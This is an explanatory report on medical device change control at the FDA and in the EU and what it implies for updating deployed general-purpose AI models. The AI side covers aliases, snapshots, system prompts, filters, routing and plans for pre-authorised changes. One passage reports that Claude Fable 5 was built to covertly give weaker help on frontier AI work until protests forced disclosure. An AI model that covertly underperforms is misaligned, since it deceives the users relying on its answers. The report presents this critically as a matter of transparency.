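# Regulating updates to deployed AI models: what medical device change control shows

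## What counts as an update to a medical device, and to an AI model?

Change control rules determine which changes a manufacturer can make to a product on its own and which need a regulator's permission first. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies such rules to medical devices. Congress gave the agency authority over the safety and effectiveness of devices in 1976, with physical objects in mind, and in 1987 the FDA proposed to treat some stand-alone software as a device too. The agency has since allowed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices onto the market (Kim, 2026, *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*).

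General-purpose AI models, which the FDA calls "foundation models", perform many tasks and are built into many companies' products. Their developers change them after release far more often than device makers change devices, and under much lighter rules. Kim describes an underlying "update problem", in which software makers revise their products constantly but review before release puts a heavy burden on even small revisions.

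### How a device reaches the US market

A product is a medical device in US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. Software alone can qualify. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, as its *How to Study and Market Your Device* explains. Class I devices have minimal potential for harm. Class III devices sustain life, are implanted, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Class II devices fall between the two. Most class I devices need no submission before sale, most class II devices need a 510(k), and most class III devices need premarket approval.

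A 510(k), named after a section of the statute, is a notification in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on sale, called the predicate. The comparison covers intended use, technology and, where necessary, test performance. A De Novo request is for a new kind of device that has low to moderate risk and no predicate. Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding submission. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence, including clinical data, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

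All three depend on the intended use, meaning the medical purpose, users and patients for which the maker offers the device. For software, the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, describes intended use by two factors, borrowed from an international forum of regulators. The first is how much the information counts in the medical decision. It may settle a diagnosis or treatment, steer the patient's management, or only inform it. The second is how serious the patient's condition is. A maker can therefore change the intended use with little or no change to the code, for instance by offering a score as a definitive diagnosis instead of an aid to diagnosis.

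A manufacturer that changes its device's software without a new submission must still follow its quality system, the procedures for designing, making, labelling and servicing its devices. This system is the main control on changes between submissions, and FDA inspectors check it on site. According to FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, the US quality system rule has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2, 2026.

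Authorisation covers a particular version of a device because reviewers assess a described product, with its inputs, test results and claims. Once the algorithm changes, those results may no longer hold. In a notorious case from the 1980s, the makers of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking for incompatibilities, and patients died. A maker therefore needs a new 510(k), according to FDA training slides, when it changes what the device is for or modifies it in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness "either way", which includes improvements. The main exception is a predetermined change control plan, described in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency reviews specified later changes together with the device, and those changes then need no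 submission of their own.

The 2019 discussion paper grouped changes to learning software into three broad kinds. A maker may improve performance, for example by retraining a breast-lesion detector on more mammograms of the same sort. It may change the inputs, for example by letting a program for one company's CT scanners accept scans from another's. Or it may change the intended use, for example by extending an adult product to children. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) linked successive FDA authorisations of the same product and found that 101 of 416 AI devices had at least one update. Makers had added a prediction task to 55 of them and changed the accepted inputs of 21. They reported retraining on new data for only six. The median gap between an authorisation and the next update was 17 months. These figures come from authorisation documents, so they omit changes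 makers made without going back to the agency.

### Locked models, adaptive models and drift

Most of those devices contain a locked model, one whose behaviour stays the same in use until the maker releases a new version. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper defines a locked algorithm more strictly, as one that "provides the same result each time the same input is applied to it". An adaptive model changes its own behaviour by a defined learning process after it goes on sale. The paper splits this process into a learning stage, in which the algorithm works out a change from new cases, and an updating stage, in which the changed version goes into use. It notes that the AI software the agency had authorised until then was typically locked.

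A locked model can still drift, meaning that its performance changes over time without a deliberate update. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms lists common sources of drift: different patients, new disease trends, and new ways of collecting data. Wu and colleagues studied the closely related problem of moving a model between hospitals. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from three US centres and scored them by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A model trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.848 on NIH X-rays and 0.645 on those from Beth Israel in Boston. Retraining it on 5,000 Beth Israel X-rays raised its Beth Israel score to 0.883 but lowered its NIH score to 0.691.

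That fall is a regression, something that worked before an update and fails after it. The team retrained the model without any special effort to protect its results at the old hospital, so a careful manufacturer might lose less. Still, the score on the original site fell for every pair of hospitals they tried, by 0.176 on average. A manufacturer that retrains its model to avoid drift therefore risks breaking what already worked.

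### Seven ways a general-purpose model changes

A general-purpose model consists of weights (the numbers set during training) and the software around them. The company that hosts the model (the provider) can change either. These changes affect both app builders, who call the model from their own programs through an interface called an API, and chat users, who talk to it in the provider's own product.

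| What changes | Who can see it | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights behind an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer model | App builders who read the release notes | App builders, by calling a fixed version instead |
| A new snapshot, a fixed model version with its own name | Anyone who checks the model's name | App builders until the old snapshot retires; chat users for a shorter time, if at all |
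| The system prompt, standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's text | The provider, unless it publishes the text | App builders who write their own |
| A filter on requests or answers | Customers, if the provider shows a notice | Usually nobody |
| Routing of a request to another model | Customers, if there is a notice or they ask | Some customers, through a setting |
| Tools and retrieval (the searches and documents that feed an answer) | Customers, when a feature disappears; seldom when a search index changes | App builders who supply their own |
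| Inference software, the code that runs the weights and selects each piece of output | The provider; others only through odd behaviour | Nobody, for a hosted model |

A company that downloads openly published weights and runs them on its own machines avoids nearly all of this, but it also has to install its own fixes.

The models behind aliases change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to the model behind the name "chat-latest" between June 24 and November 24, 2026, roughly one every seven weeks, against the 17-month median for devices. For that reason, OpenAI recommends its other models for finished products. A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model is fixed. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, though nothing in the names shows the difference. The 2025 version of Google's *Gemini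 models* said only that stable models "usually don't change", and warned that Google could replace an experimental model without notice.

Customers who refuse a new snapshot can only delay the change. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Chat users get less notice. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90, with no change to the API.

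Changes to the surrounding software can matter as much as new weights. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, telling the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on April 20. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two other changes from the same weeks, including a reduction in how long the model reasons by default before answering. Users complained first, and the company's evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. Developers who used the same models through the API were unaffected.

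When a company filters requests to a model, it matters a great deal whether users are notified. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would covertly give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, which the company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Despite this disclosure, users could not tell when the restriction had affected their own requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company agreed to make the restriction visible after a day of protest from researchers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the later arrangement, in which automated checks screen every request and a blocked one may go to a less capable model with a notice to the user. Users can turn off the switching, in which case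 the conversation pauses, but they cannot turn off the checks. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic revised the biology check in its own products, with outside cloud services to follow, so for a time the same model name could come with different filters depending on where a customer bought it.

OpenAI's router for ChatGPT was less conspicuous. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might send individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked, but The Decoder pointed out that the switch was obvious only to users who asked.

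Developers add and remove tools in the same way. In 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, an editing feature, from its GPT-5.5 chat models, though paying users could still use it on older models for a limited time. Customers mostly learn of changes to inference software after they happen. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at reading images. The models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

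Fixed weights do not make a model locked in the FDA's sense. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model name stay the same, but says that its router, safety filters and sampling code can change. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Assurance* that even with all of these frozen, the same prompt can produce different outputs on two runs. A regulator authorising "a version" of such a system would have to decide which of these layers the version includes and judge it by the range of outputs it gives for each input.

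### Prior permission and its absence

The larger difference between medical devices and AI models comes earlier, at release. Anthropic at first judged its most capable class of models too dangerous for the public because of their skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and later released Fable 5 once it had confidence in new safeguards. The company made both judgements itself. Laws now place some duties on AI developers, but the developer usually decides whether to release a general-purpose model. The FDA steps in when a product built on such a model meets the legal definition of a device, and it has confirmed that this applies to generative AI.

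Device makers thus start from an authorised version and must justify each change to it, while most general-purpose AI models have no authorised version. It is unclear how much of device change control still works without that starting point. The contrast is somewhat weaker than this implies, because device authorisation often rests on less evidence than the word suggests. Kim reports that 96% of AI-enabled devices came through the 510(k) route, which he describes as designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing. That description is too strong, since the FDA can require performance tests in a 510(k). But the maker's task is to show that the device is similar to an older product, so the evidence is often modest.

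A safety patch is a change that a provider makes mainly to stop harmful or insecure behaviour already found in a deployed system. In 2026, for example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress when a later message looks ordinary on its own, so that it can calm the exchange or withhold harmful details. A version change replaces one model with another. For example, OpenAI is shutting down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in its place.

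A defect is a fault that makes a released system work worse, or less safely, than its provider designed it to. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that should have cleared old reasoning text once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic describes the filters on its Fable models as intentionally broad, so by the company's account, when they block a biologist's harmless question, that is the result of a design choice rather than a defect.

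## Which changes to device software need permission first?

When a device maker changes its software, the maker first decides whether the FDA must review the change before release. For devices that came through the 510(k) or De Novo routes, the regulation 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) sets the test. The maker must submit a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a "major change or modification in the intended use". The maker cannot lawfully sell the changed version until the FDA clears it, meaning the agency accepts the 510(k).

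In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the FDA tells makers to start by assessing the risks a change could create. If that assessment shows a possible significant effect, the maker must submit a new 510(k) even when every later test goes well. The maker's purpose also matters. A company that changes its device to significantly improve clinical outcomes, reduce a known risk or respond to reports of harm will probably need a new 510(k), whatever the rest of its analysis shows.

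The FDA concedes that it and device makers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. It first issued guidance on the terms in 1997 and tried to revise it in 2011. Industry objected that the revision would multiply submissions, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by statute, as the law firm Sidley recounts in *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes* (2017). The current guidance, from 2017, consists of a general document and a companion for software. Neither is legally binding, but both show how the agency interprets the regulation.

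### The software flowchart

The software guide contains a flowchart. A maker takes each change through it separately and then considers all the changes together.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | File a note | Go to 2 |
| 2. Does it only return the software to the specification of the last cleared version? | File a note | Go to 3a |
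| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version does not already control? | New 510(k) | Go to 3b |
| 3b. Does it require a new or altered safeguard against significant harm? | New 510(k) | Go to 4 |
| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) | Check a few further factors, then file a note |

Question 1 covers changes such as closing a security hole or adding a passcode for remote users. The maker still has to check for side effects, and if it finds any, it goes on to the other questions.

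The answer to question 2 depends on whether the mistake was in the code or in the requirement. The FDA gives two examples in which a laboratory analyser mixes new records with old ones. In the first, the requirement was sound but programmers had coded it wrongly, so the maker can correct the code and file a note. In the second, the requirement itself was badly worded. The maker has to rewrite it and build a separate database, which changes the specification, so the fix goes on to question 3a. A detailed specification therefore allows a maker to make some later changes under question 2. These can even include adding a feature after clearance, if the cleared specification already described it, though the maker must still analyse the effects.

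For question 3a, significant harm means an injury or impairment that needs professional medical treatment, permanent impairment, or death. Software faults are systematic, so makers often cannot estimate how likely one is to hurt somebody. When they cannot, the FDA tells them to consider only severity. In one FDA example, a maker adds a new calculated measure to a brain-wave monitor. An error in the calculation could mislead a doctor into a wrong diagnosis, and the cleared version has no safeguard against that error, so the maker needs a new 510(k). Removing a measure that customers do not use creates no such risk.

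Under question 3b, some changes that look like plain improvements need a new 510(k). For example, the maker of an infusion pump needs one if it replaces a single alarm for a blocked line with two, so that the nurse knows whether the blockage is upstream or downstream. The change needs a 510(k) because the alarm is a necessary safeguard against serious harm. The maker of a surgical robot also needs one if it increases the distance an instrument may travel after a fault, even if it has analyzed the new limit and found it safe. Question 3b does not apply if the robot's maker keeps the limit and only calculates the movement more accurately, or if a maker adds a safeguard against a risk that the cleared version already controls well.

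Question 4 matters most for AI. The FDA's example is a better algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. The change alters how many real events the device catches and how many false alarms it raises, so the maker must submit it to the FDA. In the same guide, the FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and the risks stay the same.

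The maker always compares its new software with the last version the FDA cleared, which may be many releases old. This stops the maker from avoiding review by splitting a large change into small steps, none of which would need a submission alone.

### Letters to file

If the flowchart leads to no submission, the maker records the change and its reasons in a document it keeps, called a "letter to file". Nobody outside the company has to approve the letter, and the FDA does not receive a copy.

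The two outside checks both come after release. Makers must show their change records to an FDA investigator who asks for them. When a later change needs a 510(k), the maker should also describe any earlier unsubmitted changes of a kind that the original submission would have covered. The main safeguard before release is the maker's own testing. If routine tests give an unexpected result, the FDA expects the maker to go through the flowchart again.

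So the system depends on honest and competent judgement by a company that would rather avoid a submission. The FDA accepts this because its quality system rule already requires makers to review, test and document every design change, which the FDA considers enough for many changes.

### Four changes to a scan reader

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for bleeding on head CT scans of adults and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. Its cleared specification requires the program to read every slice of the scan, find at least 90% of bleeds and return an answer within three minutes. The company now wants to make four changes.

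The first is a security fix in which the company replaces a login component that has a known weakness. If its analysis finds no other effect, the company can stop at question 1 and file a note. If the new component slowed the answers beyond three minutes, the company would have to continue to the later questions. It would probably have to submit the change to the FDA under question 4, since a program of this kind is useful only if it is quick.

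The second is a bug fix. On unusually long scans the program skips the last slice, contrary to its specification. The fix brings the program back to its specification, so question 2 again leads to a note, even though the fault could have hidden a bleed. If the specification itself had capped the number of slices, raising the cap would be a new design, and the company would have to answer questions 3a to 4.

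The third change is retraining on 20,000 scans from hospitals that became customers after clearance. This is neither a security change nor a return to specification. Under question 3a, the retrained model might miss bleeds that the old one caught, much as the collapsed-lung models that Wu and colleagues retrained got worse at their original hospitals. The company could reply that a radiologist still reads every scan, so the cleared product already controls that risk. It would have a harder time with question 4, because retraining changes which bleeds the program finds, as in the heart-rhythm example. If tests showed almost identical performance, the company might argue that the effect was not significant and file a note. But if it retrained the model to find significantly more bleeds, it would probably need a new 510(k), unless a predetermined change control plan already covered the retraining.

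The fourth change is to offer the program for children, which may involve no new code. The software flowchart does not cover changes of intended use, so the company turns to the companion guide, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). The agency's web page *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* lists a new patient population among the changes that may need a new 510(k). This one almost certainly does, because the company has tested the program only on adults.

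A company cannot amend an existing 510(k), so it has to file a new one each time a change needs permission. A shorter version, the Special 510(k), lets the company rely on summaries from its own design records, but only if the change does not alter the intended use or the fundamental technology. The retrained program might qualify, but the version for children would not.

### Premarket approval and the European test

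The rule is stricter for the riskiest devices, which need premarket approval (PMA). Their makers must get FDA approval of a supplement before "any change affecting the safety or effectiveness of the device", not only changes with a significant effect. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes several kinds of supplement. A new medical use, or a major redesign that needs substantial clinical data, can go through a full review with outside advisers. A significant software change usually takes a 180-day supplement, often with new laboratory tests but no new clinical trial. For a minor software change, the agency and the company can review the supplement together in a meeting. A change in the patients treated may require a whole new application. Makers may put certain safety changes into effect before approval, but FDA conditions of approval exclude software from that route.

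Each year, makers tell the FDA about most changes that do not affect safety or effectiveness, although they can leave out trivial ones. The FDA therefore gets regular reports of small changes to these devices, but not to 510(k) devices.

In the European Union, independent organizations called notified bodies certify most devices above the lowest risk class, and device makers pay them for the work. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, explains that a maker needs its notified body's approval for planned changes to an approved design or to the intended use or claims. In the chapter's example, a program for detecting one kind of dementia learns, in use, to detect another. This is a new intended purpose, so the maker needs a new assessment.

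Europe's most detailed test of a "significant change" applies to "legacy" devices, which makers certified under the rules in force before May 2021. These devices may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk, as long as their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. A maker that significantly changes a device has to certify it under the newer, stricter regulation, which costs far more than a single extra submission. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), endorsed by a committee of national regulators, sets out the test in charts.

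The four changes to the scan reader are classified much as they are in the United States. A security update is not significant, and neither is a bug fix that restores the original specification, provided the balance of benefit and risk does not get worse. Adding a new patient group is significant, but narrowing the group is not. Retraining is less certain, because the software chart lists "change of an algorithm" as significant without qualification, while the accompanying text limits this to changes that affect how the device works or is controlled and that may alter the diagnosis or therapy. Retraining a bleeding detector would probably be significant under either version.

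The European guidance is more lenient on corrections. Once the national authority has accepted a corrective action, the resulting design change normally counts as non-significant, whereas in the US a change made to reduce a known risk is likely to need a new 510(k). But European makers have less freedom to decide alone. They must justify each decision in writing, and if a notified body issued the certificate, it verifies the changes beforehand or during regular surveillance. The Medical Device Coordination Group tells makers who are in doubt to ask their notified body, which can confirm in writing that the old certificate still holds.

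The European Commission proposed a clearer system in December 2025. Notified bodies would sort changes into three groups: those that makers can introduce without notice, those that need notice but no approval, and those that need approval first, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). A maker and its notified body could also agree on a change control plan in advance. The European Parliament's public health committee has since backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the proposal is not yet law.

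### How often makers retrained their models

Public records up to mid-2023 partly show how the default rule affected AI devices. Wu and colleagues began with the FDA's list of 521 AI device authorisations and added 46 later ones that named a listed device as their predicate. They counted an authorisation as an update when the new device and its predicate both used AI and had the same maker and FDA product code. They used software to match variant spellings of company names and search the documents for predicates, then checked the results by hand.

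The six devices whose makers reported retraining on new data make up 1.4% of the 416 in the study. For three of them, the makers mentioned only more data or a larger dataset. These were Syngo.CT CaScoring, which assesses calcium in the heart's arteries, AI-Rad Companion, which analyses lung scans, and BriefCase, which flags rib fractures. The makers of the other three gave figures. Quantib Prostate's updated algorithm was trained on 400 scans. Genius AI, a breast cancer detector, had twice as much training data as before, and Caption Ejection Fraction, which measures how well the heart pumps, had 30% more, from three ultrasound devices and two clinical sites.

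The true number is probably higher. The makers of another 22 devices described their changes only in terms such as "additional algorithmic enhancements", and some of those changes may have been retraining. If all of them were, the share would still be under 7%. The count also leaves out retraining that a maker covered with a letter to file, and the matching method would miss an update if the maker had chosen another company's product as the predicate. The letters are not public, so the size of the undercount is unknown.

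Under the flowchart, makers can fix many faults without a new submission, so Wu and colleagues overstate the rule when they write that a change to an authorised model requires one. But their description is close to the truth for retraining to get better results, the change that matters most in machine learning.

A new 510(k) is easier to justify if it also gives the company something new to sell. That fits the data, in which new prediction tasks were far more common than reported retraining. The researchers think companies have a stronger economic incentive to market new features than to improve the original model. They also cite obstacles such as the cost of new data and expert labels, and the small number of customers for many of these products. Every device in the study was under the same FDA system, so it is unclear from the count how much of the shortfall in retraining is due to the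 rule.

As written, the rule rewards a company for writing a detailed specification at the start, fixing its code to meet that specification, and saving up improvements until it has enough for a submission. It discourages frequent small gains in accuracy and can delay a better safeguard, as with the infusion pump alarms. It also gives a company a reason to describe a change as minor.

There is a good case for reviewing retraining closely, but the rule applies only when the maker changes something. If a locked model's performance drifts, the maker has nothing to submit, and Wu and colleagues note that the FDA does not require postmarket surveillance for 510(k) devices. A company can therefore leave a deteriorating model alone without review, but will probably need a new 510(k) if it retrains the model to fix it.

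## How does a pre-authorised change plan work, and how often is it used?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review such retraining, and other changes a maker expects to make, before the maker carries them out. In its marketing submission, the maker describes these changes and the tests that each changed version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make the changes, run the tests and release the result without going back to the agency. Plans are optional, and few devices have one.

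### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed pre-authorised change plans in its 2019 discussion paper. A plan then had two parts, whose names some makers still use. The "pre-specifications" described what the maker meant to change, and the "algorithm change protocol" described how it would keep the device safe while doing so. The agency began authorising plans before it had a statute or guidance on them. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, a program that guides medical staff through a heart ultrasound, together with a plan for later changes to the software.

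In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, giving pre-authorised change plans a specific legal basis. A maker does not need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may attach conditions, such as performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan. For De Novo devices, the FDA relies on its separate power to set special controls, which are requirements for one type of device.

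Section 515C covers every kind of device, including those without software. It also took effect without further rules, so makers could submit plans before the FDA had finished its guidance (Paulsen (2024), in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*). Slides by Paulsen, an FDA official, add that the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A maker therefore cannot justify an inadequate product by promising to improve it under a plan.

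The section also requires any other company that uses the device as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker has since changed under the plan. Otherwise a change that no reviewer had examined could become the benchmark for other products. The changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

The FDA issued draft guidance on pre-authorised change plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final text in December 2024. It reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The reissued version still recommends three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, also list a decision flowchart and example scenarios, both already in the December 2024 text.

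### What a maker can plan

The description of modifications lists each change the maker intends to make, the reasons for it and the performance the maker expects. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, all intended to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. As in the 2019 paper, a maker may retrain for better performance or widen the inputs, including, within limits, to a new kind of data such as the patient's age. It may also improve the device for a particular group of the authorised patients once it has enough data on them.

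A plan cannot change a device's intended use. The FDA thinks a plan should generally not change the indications for use either (the stated conditions and patients for which the maker offers the device), because most such changes are difficult to assess in advance. One possible exception is naming an additional compatible device. The guidance also excludes changes that would not need a submission anyway.

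The company with the head-scan reader could therefore use its plan to retrain the reader on scans from new hospitals or to support another company's scanner, but not to release the version for children. The FDA's guidance also gives hypothetical examples, and five of them show which changes the agency would allow in a plan.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
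|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity close to the original | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Program that analyses skin lesions | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Program that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
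| Assistant for shoulder ultrasound | Better detection of abnormalities | A claim of better results in some children, although the device already covers children |
| Program that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |

In the intensive-care example, the maker retrained the model to improve sensitivity and found that the new version could also predict instability. It needs a new submission to make that claim, because its plan contained no method for testing predictions. In the ventilator example, the maker made exactly the change it had planned, but had to use a different reference standard, the accepted truth against which it scores the program's answers. The FDA treats even this as a change outside the plan.

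The maker also has to say how each change will reach users. A global change gives every copy of the device the same new version, while a local change adapts the device to one hospital or even one patient. For local changes, the FDA expects the maker to explain which local conditions justify the adaptation and to keep the labelling accurate for each site.

Changes can also be manual, with people taking some of the steps or decisions, or automatic, with the software updating itself. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that makers set boundaries on what the software may alter. Paulsen's slides list other things reviewers would probably look at, including how the maker will monitor performance across sites and how users will learn of automatic changes. The FDA wants plans to describe specific changes, which is difficult for continuous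 learning because its purpose is to adapt to data that nobody has yet seen.

### The modification protocol

The modification protocol contains the method for each planned change. The FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and recommends a table linking each change to the methods that apply to it.

The maker explains where new data will come from, which patients will qualify and how experts will establish the right answer for each case. Test cases must stay separate from the cases used to train and tune the model, and should generally come from different sites. This separation is hard to maintain when a company updates often. Engineers who reuse one test set gradually learn what scores well on those patients, and the results then overstate the model's performance. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data to explain how they will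 prevent this.

For retraining, the maker states in the plan which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a date or signs of drift. A maker whose plan covers drift can repair a deteriorating model without a new submission. The plan does not oblige the maker to do so, because the FDA does not treat failure to carry out a planned change as a deviation.

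Performance evaluation determines whether a new version may go on sale. The maker sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance, and tests the whole device, including functions it did not mean to change. It compares the new version with the previous one and also with the original, to prevent a slow decline in performance. If a maker compared each version only with its predecessor and tolerated a loss of two percentage points each time, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without failing a test.

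The update procedures cover delivery, labelling, notice to users and monitoring. The FDA asks whether users can read the new labelling before an update or decline the update, and whether the maker has criteria for a rollback. It also asks whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data through the new version and tell patients and users if the results differ in a way that matters clinically.

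### A worked acceptance test

Suppose a company sells a program that detects wrist fractures on X-rays, and its plan allows retraining. The main acceptance criterion concerns sensitivity, the share of real fractures that the program finds. A test on a limited number of patients only estimates this share, so the company calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance differences in which patients were tested. The lower end of that range must be at least 0.87.

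The retrained program finds 360 of 400 fractures, a sensitivity of 0.90. A common formula for the lower end is

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed sensitivity and n is the number of fractures. The square root comes to 0.015, and 1.96 times that is 0.029, so the lower end is 0.871 and the program passes. If the company had tested it on only 200 fractures and it had found 180, the sensitivity would again be 0.90, but the lower end would be 0.858 and the program would fail. It would have needed to find 182.

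The program is equally good in both cases, but the smaller test is weaker evidence. The rule protects patients from versions that did well by luck, though it also rejects some good ones. A program whose true sensitivity is exactly 0.90 would pass a test on 400 fractures only about half the time, and a test on 1,000 fractures about 87% of the time. If one X-ray in five shows a fracture, the company would have to collect and label about 5,000 X-rays for the larger test, unless it selected patients with fractures.

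The choice of formula also matters, because the common one sets the lower end slightly too high when sensitivity is high. The Wilson method, an alternative, gives a lower end of 0.867 for 360 out of 400, which leaves the program two detected fractures short of passing. A careful plan fixes the formula in advance, since a company could otherwise choose one after seeing the result.

Sensitivity cannot be the only criterion, because a company can always find more fractures by lowering the program's threshold for reporting one, which also produces more false alarms. The FDA therefore asks companies how they will prevent a gain in sensitivity from causing too large a drop in specificity, the share of patients without a fracture whom the program correctly clears.

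If the new version fails and the company cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release that version. The version already on sale stays in use. The company may repeat the test only if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault that corrupted the image files. Without this restriction, a company could keep retesting on 400 new fractures, with about an even chance of passing each time, and would eventually pass.

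### The impact assessment

In the impact assessment, the maker sets out the benefits and risks of the plan. It compares the original device with versions that each include a single change, considers possible harm and bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

Changes that are safe separately may not be safe in combination. The fracture program's maker might plan to retrain the model and also to support a new X-ray machine. If most of the new training images came from the new machine, the program could perform worse on images from the old machines. The FDA warned makers in its January 2025 webinar slides that a device's ordinary risk assessment does not replace an analysis of how planned changes combine.

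### One plan in use

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it, along with a change plan, through the De Novo route in 2024. Its maker, IMVARIA, has since used the plan to develop a second version. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the plan and the test of the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026).

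Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. When the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses version 1. The company trained the new model on the same group of patients as version 1.

Under the plan, version 2 had to meet version 1's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. It also had to pass a non-inferiority test, in which the company had to show, with an allowance for chance, that any loss in performance compared with version 1 was smaller than ten percentage points.

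The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed easily. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Among patients with well-preserved lung function, each version found only 11.8% of cases.

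The result is more reassuring about this update than about the criteria. With enough patients, a version that found 32% of cases could also have passed, although it would have missed more than a fifth of the patients that version 1 catches. The company based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, so the uncertainty from a fairly small original study made the later test easier to pass. Reusing the same patients made the comparison between versions precise, but the scans came from a collection that ended in 2018, so the test gives little information about performance on more recent patients and scanners.

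### Leaving or revising a plan

A maker with a plan can still leave a planned change undone or send it to the FDA in an ordinary submission. It cannot release a planned change without following the protocol. The FDA calls this a deviation, and also uses the term when the maker is unable to follow the plan. Because plans contain only changes that would normally need permission, a maker that deviates will probably need a new submission. For a change that was never in the plan, the maker uses the ordinary flowchart and may only need to add a note to its files.

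The FDA says that deviating from a pre-authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", the legal terms for a product that breaks the rules on how companies make and label devices. Selling such a device is illegal, and the agency can have it seized or ask a court for an injunction.

Revising the plan itself generally requires another submission. A company with well-established methods for evaluating the revision may be able to use the shorter Special 510(k), though the FDA does not list that route for a device's first plan. The agency asks for a marked-up copy of the plan where possible and focuses its review on the changes. Each device has one authorised plan at a time, and the authorisation letter gives the plan's title and version number.

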